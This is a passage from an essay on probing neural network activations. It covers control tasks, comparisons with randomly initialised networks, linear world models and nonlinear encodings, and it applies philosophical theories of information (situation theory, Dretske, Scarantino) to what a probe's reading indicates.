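Belinkov observes that control tasks suit properties of words better than properties of sentences. If a dataset of true and false statements contains each statement only once, a probe cannot rely on memorising them, so the researcher has to control for some other shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

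Pimentel and colleagues proposed a different control, which compares the information in an activation before and after the researcher applies a function to it. Belinkov reports that later work found this control almost equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's, in theory and in practice.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more basic objection by questioning the assumption that only the probe, and not the activations, can contribute to learning a control task's random labels. The objection seems right, because a probe can memorise a tag for "dog" only if the activation makes "dog" recognisable. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags and would rank as the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests indicated the opposite.

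High selectivity is evidence that a probe did more than memorise words, but the layer it read from need not have learned anything. Hewitt and Liang put a layer with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on that layer reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6. This result counts against the view of Barez and colleagues, who still present selectivity as the standard control and say that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property.

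### Networks with random weights

A more direct control is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares trained networks with 100 randomised copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews easily beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for part of speech were significantly better than those on the randomised copies only at the middle layers.

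The comparison measures what training added to a layer, which can be nothing even when a concept is easy to decode. Much of the information about part of speech is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers, so the paper does not conclude that the other layers lack it.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a theoretical reason to expect such results. Suppose an untrained network computes d numbers from each input x, each of them a random function ψ of x. For a broad class of smooth properties, the value z(x) is a weighted average over all the random functions the network might have had:

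z(x) = the average of β·ψ(x), where β is the weight for each function

A linear probe can give each of the network's d functions its weight β divided by d. The probe's output is then an average over a random sample of functions, and it approaches z(x) as the sample grows. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest value the functions can take and R measures how much weight the property needs. If K = 1 and R = 10, the bound is about 0.024 for an activation with 4,096 entries.

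Cover's theorem concerns a finite set of points, so a held-out test can expose a probe that only fits those points. But this result holds for the whole distribution of inputs, so the probe would also pass a held-out test. The random network would then linearly represent the property by Lee and colleagues' definition.

Even with this result, a random network of realistic size may be far too small to decode some concepts. R may be enormous for a property that does not vary smoothly with the wording, such as whether a statement about a city is true.

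### Linear world models

Kutluozen and colleagues define a stricter condition than linear decodability. Let z be a list of properties of the input, such as the positions of objects in a picture, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Write the activation as

h = Wz + μ + ε

where W assigns a direction to each property, μ is constant, and ε is everything else in h, uncorrelated with z. The network has a *linear world model* of z if the variance of ε is at most σ² times the variance of Wz, for some small σ². Most of the variation in the activations then comes from the listed properties. The opposite extreme is a rich, curved set of activations in which the properties happen to be linearly readable but account for little of the variation. An ordinary probe can succeed in both cases, so Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests.

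*Reverse predictivity* runs the probe backwards, predicting the activations from the properties, and measures R², the share of variance the predictions account for. Suppose two entries of an activation copy two properties, and 998 others vary just as much for unrelated reasons. The forward probe has an R² of 1, but the reverse R² is 2/1,000. Since a few properties can predict variation along only a few directions, the paper also compares the reverse R² with a ceiling, which is the share of variance in an equal number of leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

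*Spectral concentration* tests whether those leading components are themselves linear functions of the properties. It scales the components to equal variance, then averages the share of each component's variance that the properties predict.

*Transfer* trains the probe under one condition and tests it under another, such as a different style of drawing.

Kutluozen and colleagues tried the tests on a simulation in which z was a point's two coordinates in a square. They passed the coordinates through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then a small network. With random weights, the coordinates could be decoded almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. At 1,024 units, forward R² was 1.00 with or without training. Reverse R² was about 0.2 for random weights, 0.78 for weights trained to report the coordinates, and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. The penalty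 probably raised reverse R² because reading a coordinate from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so penalising them favours directions with more variance.

The other tests distinguished trained networks from random ones less sharply at this width. Spectral concentration was 0.71 for random weights and close to 1 after training. When the probe was trained on points near the centre and tested on points further out, R² was 0.89 for random weights and nearly 1 for trained ones.

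### Results on vision models

To test real models, Kutluozen and colleagues made 20,000 cartoon scenes, half in an underwater style and half in a Western style, and probed for the positions of four people and two animals. The table gives results for two pretrained models, their untrained versions and the raw pixels. Transfer is the correlation between predicted and true positions in the other style.

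| Source of h | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16, pretrained | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| DINOv3-B/16, untrained | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 | – |

Pretraining made a clear difference to DINOv3, affecting its reverse R² more than its forward R². The five other vision transformers also had a higher reverse R² than their untrained versions. But a linear probe decoded the positions best from the raw pixels, so a forward R² of 0.91 is no evidence that a network has learned about position. The untrained ResNet-50 did better than the pretrained one on transfer, but Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their counts because its untrained version uses uncalibrated normalisation statistics.

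The results also held for celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, where pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling and untrained ones 7% to 11%. On 3D Shapes, a set of images of simple rendered objects, the order reversed. Reverse R² was 0.11 for pretrained DINOv3, 0.67 for the untrained version and 0.84 for raw pixels. Simple factors such as size and colour account for much of the variation between these images, so a network whose activations stay close to its input scores well without learning anything. High scores therefore do not show that a network has learned a linear world model.

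Kutluozen and colleagues stress that low scores rule out only a linear world model of the chosen properties. A network that encoded a property faithfully along a curve would also score low.

### Must a concept take up much of the variance?

There is some reason to doubt that a concept is really encoded if it accounts for only a tiny share of the variance. If most of the variation lies in directions the probe ignores, it may determine how the network handles unfamiliar inputs. Kutluozen and colleagues expect interventions along such a probe's direction to work on familiar inputs and less well on unfamiliar ones, but they have not tested this.

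But encoding should not require a large share of the variance. A language model has to track many things besides grammatical number. If 4,096 uncorrelated entries vary equally and one of them gives the subject's number, that entry accounts for about 0.02% of the variance. It still determines the subject's number exactly, and the next layer can use it by giving it a large weight.

Better models would also score worse under this requirement. Across three sizes of DINOv3, forward R² rose from 0.86 for the smallest to 0.91 for the largest, while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. It would be odd to say that the largest model encodes position least well because it also encodes more of everything else. Kutluozen and colleagues do not expect general-purpose models to have linear world models, and they treat the definition as one end of a scale.

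### Concepts encoded non-linearly

Some concepts do not correspond to a single direction. Lee and colleagues list several cases that count against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and three other language models represent numbers along a spiral when they do two-digit addition. A recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, represented the position of a token in concentric layers.

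How much a linear probe misses depends on what it has to predict. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, a linear probe can pick out Tuesday, because a straight line can separate any one day from the others, but no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. If the probe has to predict the day's number from 1 to 7, the best linear rule accounts for only about two thirds of the variance, even though each point on the circle corresponds to exactly one day. Concentric rings are harder still. If the activations for inputs with Z form a small ring inside a larger ring of activations for inputs without it, no straight line separates the two groups, although distance from the centre does.

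A linear probe can even miss concepts that the network represents as directions. A network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions then overlap, so a weighted sum that reads one concept also picks up interference from others. A non-linear decoder can sometimes separate the concepts if only a few are active at a time.

More flexible probes can find what linear ones miss, but they make it less clear how much the probe itself contributes. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions with 31.85% accuracy, and an attention probe did so with 87.98%. Part of that gap may arise because the attention probe can combine activations from several positions, rather than because it is non-linear. *Reasoning Theater* argues that the attention probe reads out information instead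 of computing the answer itself, because a version trained on random labels scored only 28.24%. That control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, in which a word kept the same random tag each time it recurred, so a powerful probe could learn the tags and score well. If the labels are random for every question, a probe can't learn anything from them that carries over to new questions, so even a very powerful one would score close to chance.

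## Information as a lawlike constraint between types of situation

Accuracy, usable information and explained variance are averages over a set of inputs, so they measure how well activations predict a concept across that set. They do not show what one activation indicates about one sentence, or whether the relation would hold for untested sentences. Situation theory, which grew out of logic and the philosophy of language, starts from single cases and explains them by general laws. For example, smoke over a particular hill carries the information that there is a fire there, because a lawlike relation connects situations with smoke to situations with fire.

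The logician Jon Barwise and the philosopher John Perry set out the theory in *Situations and Attitudes* (1983). As Akman explains in *Situational Semantics*, they based their account of what sentences mean on the information that one part of the world carries about another. On this view, sentences carry information in the same general way that smoke carries information about fire.

### Situations, types and constraints

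A situation is a limited part of the world, such as a class, a war or a scene from someone's window. It contains particular things with particular properties and relations, and it leaves most questions about the world open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) gives the example of Mary buying cheese at the local market. This situation makes it true that Mary bought cheese, but not that Armstrong landed on the Moon, because Armstrong has no part in it.

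A situation *type* is a way that many situations can be. If we replace Mary with a blank, we get the type of situation in which somebody buys cheese. Akman notes that situation theory uses relations that a thinking creature could recognise, rather than arbitrary mathematical sets.

A *constraint*, written T ⇒ T′, is a lawlike relation between two types. If it holds, each situation of type T comes with one of type T′ that is connected to it in the relevant way. The theory uses this to define what one situation indicates about another:

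s being of type T indicates that s′ is of type T′ if T ⇒ T′ and s is relevantly connected to s′.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's main example is a radar screen. T is the type of situation in which a dot moves up the screen, and T′ is the type in which a plane flies north. If T ⇒ T′ holds, a rising dot indicates that the plane connected to it is flying north. The constraint covers every dot and every plane. When two planes are in the air and two dots are on the screen, the connection between a particular dot and a particular plane determines which dot carries information about flight A123.

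Barwise and Perry distinguish three main sources of constraints. *Necessary* constraints follow from how properties are related. They include mathematical truths and facts such as that every kiss is a touch. *Natural* constraints are laws of nature, such as those that make a thrown ball fall. *Conventional* constraints depend on the practices of a community, as when a ringing bell means the end of class. People can break conventions. For example, a girl can tease her brother by saying "Here's a cookie" when there isn't one. Real systems usually combine several kinds of constraint. A radar, for example, relies on natural laws about how radio waves reflect off aircraft and on the convention that north is at the top of the screen.

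### Background conditions and attunement

Most constraints hold only under certain background conditions. If the radar breaks, the dot may move up the screen while the plane flies south. Barwise and Perry deal with such cases by adding the conditions to the left-hand side. If B stands for "the radar is working properly", the constraint that really holds is

T and B ⇒ T′

The broken radar is then not a counterexample, because it does not satisfy B. Barwise and Perry say the same of a broken telephone. A ringing tone normally means that a phone is ringing at the other end. When the line is faulty, the usual constraints don't apply, so the fault doesn't break any law or convention.

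Adding the condition B could make any constraint immune to evidence. If someone says the radar is "working properly" only when the dot matches the plane, no observation could refute T and B ⇒ T′. To avoid this, we have to be able to tell whether B holds without first checking T′. An engineer can do this for a radar by testing the transmitter and the display, but it is much harder to do for a probe.

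Animals and people rely on constraints without being able to state them. Barwise and Perry call this being *attuned* to a constraint. Their example is a bird that treats a clear view of something as a clear path to it. This worked where birds evolved because there was no glass, so the bird didn't need to know that the constraint depended on that condition. Near windows, the same attunement misleads it. Similarly, an air traffic controller who doesn't realise that the radar has broken will keep trusting it and may give the pilot absurd instructions.

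A situation carries information whether or not anything is attuned to it. Tree rings carried information about a tree's age before anyone learned to count them. So if "encode" means standing in a lawlike relation to a concept, activations can encode a concept that no later layer responds to.

### Laws and accidents

Barwise and Perry take it as basic that one type of situation can *involve* another, without defining constraints in simpler terms. They require only that what happens conforms to the constraints. A pattern that holds without exception may still be an accident rather than a constraint, and accidental patterns do not carry information. On the view they call Humean, after David Hume, a constraint is just the pattern of what happens. They reject this view for their theory because it would imply that there is meaning in too many places, although they admit that it may be right in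 some deeper sense.

*Information Flow* (Barwise and Seligman, 1997), which develops the theory mathematically, describes a case that shows why the distinction matters. Suppose moonlight reflected from a waterfall happens to flash the Morse code for SOS. A hiker sees it and reports a climber in trouble, and by chance there is one. Now suppose this coincidence recurs for months, so often that the flashes become a good statistical guide to accidents. Barwise and Seligman hold that the flashes still carry no information about climbers, because nothing links the flashes to the accidents.

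Someone with only the rescue records could not tell this case from one with a real link, which is a serious practical difficulty for the account. The two cases still differ, because we have reason to expect a working flashlight to keep responding to its switch but no reason to expect a coincidence to continue next month.

### Connecting facts

A constraint relates types, so it cannot by itself yield information about a named individual. Israel and Perry (1990) illustrate this in *What is Information?* with an X-ray of a dog called Jackie. The constraint is that an X-ray with a certain pattern comes from a dog with a broken leg. Given only this constraint, the pattern carries the information that the dog in this X-ray has a broken leg, which they call *pure* information. The information that Jackie has a broken leg, which they call *incremental*, also requires the connecting fact that the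 X-ray is of Jackie.

In *Information and Architecture* (1991), Israel and Perry discuss a thermometer in a physician's office. The staff always shake it down after use and store it in a cool place, so a high reading must come from the latest patient. The reading then indicates that whoever last had the thermometer in their mouth has a fever. It indicates that Elwood has a fever only given the connecting fact that the thermometer was in Elwood's mouth. An error can therefore have two different causes. Someone may have forgotten to shake the thermometer down, which violates a background condition, or may have written Elwood's name next to another patient's reading.

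### The Xerox principle

Information can pass through a chain. If a video recording indicates how the dot moved, and the dot's movement indicates where the plane was going, then the recording indicates where the plane was going. The philosopher Fred Dretske named this the *Xerox principle*, after the photocopier:

If s₁ being of type T₁ indicates that s₂ is of type T₂, and s₂ being of type T₂ indicates that s₃ is of type T₃, then s₁ being of type T₁ indicates that s₃ is of type T₃.

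In situation theory, the principle holds because constraints are transitive: if T₁ ⇒ T₂ and T₂ ⇒ T₃, then T₁ ⇒ T₃.

If two constraints are chained and each holds only under its own background condition, the chain holds only when both conditions are met. Barwise and Perry imagine one constraint that applies until midnight on December 31, 1999, and another that applies only from then on. Each may be useful in its own time, but no situation satisfies both conditions, so nobody could use the two together.

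### Channels

The definition of indication requires situations to be "relevantly connected" but leaves that phrase undefined. Barwise and Seligman address this by treating connections as objects in their own right. They start with a *classification*, which consists of a set of particular things called tokens, a set of types, and a relation that specifies which tokens are of which types. The tokens no longer have to be situations.

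Their example is a flashlight. One classification sorts bulbs at particular moments into types such as "lit", and another sorts switches into types such as "on". A third sorts whole flashlights. A map called an *infomorphism* links each part to the whole. It consists of two functions that run in opposite directions. One takes each flashlight c to its part, such as its bulb, and the other takes each type α of the part to a type α* of the whole. For example, it takes "lit" to "has a lit bulb". The two functions have to fit together:

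the part of c is of type α if and only if c is of type α*

A *channel* is a set of such maps from several parts into one whole. The tokens of the whole connect the parts, so a switch and a bulb are connected if they belong to the same flashlight. Relative to the channel, the switch's being on carries the information that the bulb is lit if every flashlight in the channel with its switch on has a lit bulb.

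Information in this sense is therefore always true. If this switch is on, its flashlight has a switch that is on. By the constraint, that flashlight has a lit bulb, so the bulb connected to the switch is lit.

It also follows that information need not run in the same direction as causes. Suppose a flashlight has a slider and a push button, and someone turns it on with the button. Pushing the button caused the light, but the light doesn't carry the information that anyone pushed the button, because the slider would have had the same effect. Information also doesn't require any causal influence between the two things. If two divers have synchronised stopwatches, one reaching zero indicates that the other has too, although neither affects the other.

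It matters which way a constraint runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia states the radar constraint from a rising dot to a plane flying north in one passage, and from the plane to the dot in another. If the radar is good and only planes are in the air, both may hold. But suppose a flock of geese flying north also produces a rising dot. Every plane flying north still produces one, so the constraint from plane to dot still holds, but the constraint the controller needs, from dot to plane, fails.

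### Constraints with exceptions

A flashlight with a dead battery stays dark when its switch is on. Barwise and Seligman allow for such exceptions with a *local logic*, which consists of a classification, a set of constraints, and a set of *normal* tokens that satisfy all the constraints. Other tokens may violate them, so someone who reasons with "on ⇒ lit" will be right about every normal flashlight but may be wrong about the rest.

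We can also describe the same case using two channels. One contains only flashlights with working batteries, and "on ⇒ lit" holds there without exception. The other also contains flashlights with dead batteries, so the constraint fails there. Barwise and Seligman say that, relative to the first channel but not the second, the switch on a working flashlight carries the information that the bulb is lit.

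Once someone has fixed the channel, it is an objective question whether the constraint holds in it, so information is not simply a matter of choice. The battery has to be working, but nobody has to know that it is. The choice of channel still needs some justification, because a person who could leave out every counterexample could make almost anything carry information about anything else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes Seligman's later version, from 2014, which adds probabilities. In this version, a constraint holds if its counterexamples have a total probability of zero. Counterexamples can still occur, just as a dart thrown at random at a board always hits some exact point, even though the probability of hitting any given point is zero. This condition is still very strict, and philosophers disagree about whether information requires one this strict.

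### A probe as a constraint

Barwise, Perry, Israel and Seligman developed these ideas before the first probing studies appeared in 2015, so applying them to probes means extending the theory. The parts correspond fairly naturally. Take a linear probe for whether a sentence has a plural subject:

| | Radar | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| s | the dot | the activation h |
| T | it moves up the screen | w·h + b is greater than 0 |
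| s′ | the plane | the input sentence |
| T′ | it flies north | it has a plural subject |
| Connection | the dot comes from the plane's echo | one forward pass computes h from the sentence |
| Background conditions | the radar works, and only planes are in the air | the weights, layer and position stay the same, and inputs are of a certain kind |

A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. In Barwise and Seligman's terms, each forward pass is a token of the whole, with an input and an activation as its parts. A positive score carries the information that the subject is plural only if every positive-scoring forward pass in the channel has an input with a plural subject.

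In Israel and Perry's terms, a positive probe score can carry the pure information that whatever sentence produced the activation has a plural subject. To learn that "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" has a plural subject, the researcher also needs a record of which forward pass processed that sentence. If a bug shifts the labels in the data file by one row, the probe's measured accuracy may fall to chance. The constraint between activations and sentences would still hold, because the mistake is about the connecting facts, in this case which label belongs to which activation.

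The step from text to activation is clearly lawful. Given the weights, the text determines h by fixed arithmetic, so the type "the input is this exact text" involves the type "the activation is this exact vector". This constraint is necessary, provided the computer calculates correctly. It covers texts nobody has run through the network, including nonsense and text in languages absent from its training data.

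But a probe goes from the activation to the concept. For a positive score to indicate a plural subject, no singular sentence in the channel may receive a positive score. If every input has either a singular or a plural subject, the constraint

positive score ⇒ plural subject

is equivalent to

singular subject ⇒ no positive score

This second form shows how a constraint from h to Z can be lawful even though h has no influence on the sentence. It is lawful if there is a general reason why the network never gives a singular sentence an activation on the positive side of the boundary. The constraint in the opposite direction, from a plural subject to a positive score, is not enough. A probe with an enormous b satisfies it by giving every input a positive score, so its scores don't indicate whether the subject is plural.

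The constraint from h to Z also depends on which inputs can occur. A shopping list has no grammatical subject, but the network still computes an activation from it, and the probe's score may be positive. So the researcher has to limit the constraint to a certain kind of input, such as English sentences with a subject.

If the probe makes some mistakes, the reliability of its positive scores also depends on how common each kind of sentence is. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of sentences with plural subjects and 95% of those with singular subjects. If the two kinds are equally common, 95% of its positive scores are right. But if only 500 out of 10,000 sentences have plural subjects, the probe gives positive scores to 475 of them and to 475 of the 9,500 singular ones. Only half of its positive scores are then right, although neither the network nor the probe has changed.

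### Choosing the type

The objection that Pimentel and colleagues raised against mutual information still applies when the constraint is lawlike. Let T* be the type that covers every activation this network computes from a sentence with a plural subject. If the network maps different texts to different activations, the constraint T* ⇒ plural subject holds by mathematical necessity, even if the weights are random.

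A linear probe's success is more interesting because it concerns a simple type. "w·h + b is greater than 0" picks out one side of a flat boundary, whereas T* may amount to an endless list of vectors. Akman's remark that situation theory deals with relations that thinking creatures can recognise suggests a reason to exclude T*. But it doesn't establish which types a network or a researcher can recognise, and a curved boundary might be as good as a flat one. Choosing a type therefore raises the same problem as choosing a family of decoders in the theory of usable information. The constraint account adds the requirement that the chosen type's relation to the concept must hold for a reason.

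### Concepts that depend on the world

The text and the rules of English determine whether a subject is plural. Other concepts involve a further link between the text and the world. Suppose someone writes "It's pouring here" to a chatbot, and a probe on the chatbot's activations gives a positive score for rain. The activation may indicate that the message mentions rain where the writer is, and the message may indicate that it is raining there, because people usually describe the weather truthfully. If both hold, then by the Xerox principle the activation indicates that it is raining.

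Each link has its own background conditions. The link from activation to text depends on the network and the kind of text, and the link from text to weather depends on the writer not joking, lying or quoting a novel. Suppose the probe works only on literary prose, and only casual messages reliably indicate the weather. Each link would be useful by itself, but the chain would carry no information about rain, as in Barwise and Perry's example of the two constraints that meet at midnight.

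A different causal chain connects activations to the truth of a statement about a city. Typing "The city of Paris is in France" into a dataset doesn't make it true, and someone could just as easily type "The city of Paris is in Japan". If activations distinguish the two, it is probably because the network was trained on texts that put Paris in France, which people wrote because Paris is there. The location of Paris thus explains both why the sentence is true and why the network gives it the activation it does. Similarly, the two stopwatches agree because of how the divers set them.

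This explanation also assumes that the relevant facts have not changed since training. If a country moves its capital after training ends, the sentence that names the old capital becomes false, but a network with the same weights still produces the same activation for it, and the probe still gives it the same positive score. A constraint between activations and truth can therefore fail without any change to the network, the probe or the text. No such event could change whether the sentence has a plural subject.

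It also can't extend to facts that left no trace in the training text. If that text never mentioned a village, the network might still correctly place it in France because its name sounds French. The activation would then depend on a conventional constraint about place names, which fails for French-sounding towns in Louisiana.

### What a finite test set can establish

A single mistake refutes a constraint that allows no exceptions, provided the label is correct and the background conditions hold. If a probe gives a positive score to one English sentence with a singular subject, then "positive score ⇒ plural subject" is false for English sentences.

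The researcher can respond by changing T. Perhaps every sentence with a score above 3 has a plural subject, even though some with a score of 0.1 do not. The new constraint covers fewer sentences and needs a new test, because the researcher chose the threshold after seeing the mistakes. The researcher can also legitimately narrow the background conditions if the excluded sentences can be recognised in advance, for example by their length or language. Excluding them just because the probe got them wrong would be circular, like defining a working radar as one whose dots are right. Alternatively, the researcher can look for a weaker relation that allows exceptions.

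A test with no mistakes supports the constraint but does not prove it. Suppose a probe gives positive scores to 200 test sentences and all of them have plural subjects. If the sentences are a random sample, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of positive scores are wrong among sentences from the same source. With 2,000 positive scores and no mistakes, the limit falls to about 0.15%. No finite sample can bring the limit to zero, so none can establish even Seligman's probabilistic constraint.

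There is an exception when the range of inputs is finite. Someone who cares only about the 1,200 prompts about keys and cabinets can run them all. If the probe makes no mistakes, the constraint holds for all of those prompts, and it will hold whenever anyone runs them again on the same network. But Cover's result implies that a linear probe could typically also fit labels assigned to those prompts by coin toss. A positive score would then reliably indicate "heads". The reason would be that the researcher chose w to fit the labels, which is a fact about how the probe was trained. The network contributes only activations that differ enough for the probe to tell the prompts apart.

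Held-out prompts expose this kind of fitting, but not accidental patterns shared by the training and test prompts. Barwise and Seligman make a similar point about dice. If a collection of tosses lacks some possible outcomes, generalisations may hold throughout the collection by accident. Suppose every recorded toss totalling seven was a three and a four. In that collection, a total of seven indicates that one die shows a four, but the next toss may be a two and a five.

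The prompts about keys and cabinets have the same kind of gap. In that set, a positive score that indicates a plural subject also indicates a singular second noun, so we can't tell from these prompts which of the two constraints would hold for others. Adding a million prompts with the same pattern would bring the statistical limit on mistakes close to zero, but it wouldn't help us decide between the two.

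## How strict the relation must be: certainty, laws, counterfactuals or raised probability

A linear probe for toxic messages might give a positive reading to 95% of toxic messages (its *sensitivity*) and a negative reading to 95% of harmless ones (its *specificity*). If information requires a constraint without exceptions, a positive reading doesn't carry the information that a message is toxic, because some harmless messages also get positive readings. That standard may be too strict, since almost every instrument gives some false alarms. Philosophers have proposed several other standards, and they disagree about whether the link between signal and fact has to be certain, whether it has to be lawful, and whether a false alarm can carry information.

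### Certainty

Much of the debate goes back to a definition that Dretske published in 1981. It borrows from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, the source of entropy and mutual information, but those quantities are averages over many signals. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, objects that we can average how much information two messages carry, but not the information that a grandmother had a stroke and the information that a daughter is getting married. The definition therefore concerns the content of a single signal:

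A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading, together with k, makes it certain that there is. The second condition implies that the gauge doesn't carry this information to a driver who was already certain there was fuel.

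Dretske gives three arguments against a threshold below 1, such as 0.9. First, a signal could give two facts a probability of 0.91 each and their conjunction a probability below 0.9. It would then carry the information that s is F and that s is G, but not that s is both. Second, the Xerox principle would fail. C could give B a probability of 0.91, and B could give A a probability of 0.91, while C gave A a probability below 0.9. Third, information would lose its connection with knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls, we can't know from the contents of the bag that the ball is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that we have the information that it is.

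The main objection to Dretske's definition is that too few real signals meet it. Suppes gives the example of a Geiger counter in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's article. In any complicated experiment the counter misses some particles and gives some false alarms, so by that definition a click would not carry the information that a particle had arrived. Suppes finds it absurd to conclude that such experiments convey no information.

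Suppes also accepts two of the consequences that Dretske wanted to avoid. One is that two probable facts can be less probable together, which is unsurprising because we are often less sure of a conclusion when it depends on many pieces of evidence. The other is that information decays as it passes from one source to another, which people expect and allow for. Both replies seem right, but they don't answer the argument about knowledge or show where a lower threshold should be.

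Dretske responds that we calculate these probabilities while holding certain circumstances fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, or a prankster could interfere, but communication theorists ignore such possibilities when they describe the meter as a noiseless channel. Dretske calls the fixed circumstances *channel conditions* and sets the probability that they fail at 0. They resemble Barwise and Perry's background conditions. Similarly, we call a pocket empty even though there is dust in it. Dretske admits that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic.

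This defence covers breakdowns but not ordinary mistakes. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), points out that even if we take a doorbell's wiring for granted, children sometimes ring the bell and run away. The toxicity probe can make a similar mistake when a harmless message quotes an insult. Even with the network's weights and the layer held fixed and everything working normally, the probe gives 5% of harmless messages a positive reading.

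### What the receiver knows

Because the definition includes k, the same signal can carry different information to different people. Adams, in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, imagines someone who knows that Dick Cheney is from either Texas or Wyoming. On learning that Cheney is not from Texas, this person gets the information that he is from Wyoming, but someone who doesn't know these are the only possibilities does not.

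The same can happen with a probe. Suppose a probe for plural subjects makes no mistakes on the 1,200 prompts about keys and cabinets but some on other sentences. A positive reading then carries the information that the subject is plural to a researcher who knows that the sentence is one of those prompts, but not to one who knows only that it is in English.

Critics call the definition circular because it relies on what the receiver already knows, and Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information. Dretske replies that we can apply the definition again to that prior knowledge and trace it back to earlier signals. Eventually we should reach information that didn't depend on prior knowledge. Scarantino knows of no one who has worked out this reply in detail.

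### Laws

Dretske's second definition, from the same 1981 book, has no k. In Scarantino's formulation:

r's being G carries the information that s is F if and only if there is a lawful regularity such that, given that r is G, s must be F by a law of nature or logic.

Dretske offered this as an interpretation of the first definition, but it is stricter. It requires the signal alone to guarantee the fact, by a law of nature, whereas the first definition let the receiver's knowledge help make the fact certain.

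Dretske had good reasons to appeal to laws. A thermometer on my wall reads 72°F, and your room also happens to be 72°F. The thermometer carries information about my room but not yours, because it would not have read 72°F if my room had been at another temperature. Laws also allow a signal to carry one piece of information without another, even when the two facts always go together. If every sphere in some region happens to be plastic, a brain state can carry the information that an object is spherical without also carrying the information that it is plastic.

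But if laws hold everywhere and mention no particular individuals, as many philosophers think, even fewer signals qualify. A regularity in one language model's activations would not be a law in this sense. Scarantino recounts that Dretske relaxed the requirement in 1988 and asked only for some condition, "lawful or otherwise", that explains why the correlation persists. A model's weights could be such a condition. The correlation still had to be perfect, so the toxicity probe would fail this test too.

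### Counterfactuals

In 2006, the philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed an account that does without both the law and the receiver's knowledge. It keeps only the kind of conditional that made the thermometer informative about one room and not the other:

x's being F carries information about y's being G if and only if it is non-vacuously true that, if y had not been G, x would not have been F.

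For the relation to hold, x must actually be F and y must actually be G. The word "non-vacuously" excludes facts that could not have been otherwise. On the standard theory, a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition is automatically true, so without this restriction every signal would carry information about every truth of arithmetic. With the restriction, no signal carries the information that 37 + 15 is 52, but a probe reading can still carry the information that the statement in the input is true, because the input could have been "37 + 15 = 53".

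This account is less strict about false alarms. Children may sometimes ring the bell and run away. But if none were nearby today, the bell would not have rung without the visitor, so today's ring carried information about the visitor.

Cases of *preemption* cause trouble for the counterfactual account. Suppose a room is at 70°F and a thermometer reads 70°F in the normal way, but an angel stands ready to set the thermometer to 70°F if the room is at any other temperature. The angel never acts, but because it is there, the thermometer would still have read 70°F in a warmer room. The account therefore implies that the reading carries no information about the temperature, although the thermometer is working just as it would without the angel.

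Defenders of the account can reply that Dretske's law-based definition gives the same result, because with the angel there, the reading doesn't rule out other temperatures. The thermometer can still carry the information that either the room is at 70°F or the angel intervened. This reply seems reasonable, since nobody who knew about the angel would rely on the thermometer.

For the toxicity probe, we would have to ask whether each toxic message would have received a negative reading if it had been harmless. A researcher could change "You're an idiot" to "You're an expert" and run the probe again. But there are many ways to make a message harmless, and the probe may respond differently to each. The answer then depends on which version is closest to the original, and philosophers disagree about how to judge closeness.

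### Changed probability

Scarantino tries to solve the problem of strictness by separating two things that Dretske's first definition combines. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had noticed in 1950 that "the evidence confirms the hypothesis" can mean that the hypothesis is highly probable given the evidence, or that the evidence has made it more probable than before. Scarantino applies this distinction to signals:

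- Given background data d, a signal r carries *incremental information* about s's being F exactly when it changes the probability that s is F, so that P(s is F | r, d) ≠ P(s is F | d). The information is positive if the probability rises and negative if it falls.
- The *overall support* that r gives to s's being F, relative to d, is P(s is F | r, d).

The background data are propositions that somebody may or may not know. Once they are fixed, it is an objective matter how much a signal changes the probability, just as a car's speed is objective relative to an observer. Scarantino measures the change in bits:

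incremental information = log₂ [P(s is F | r, d) / P(s is F | d)]

Mutual information is the average of this quantity over all combinations of signals and states. Individual values can be negative, although the average can't.

The definition needs no threshold, but it changes how we can describe a signal. If a signal raises the probability that s is F from 0.01 to 0.02, Scarantino says that it carries information *about* s's being F. Saying that it carries the information *that* s is F would wrongly suggest that the signal establishes this.

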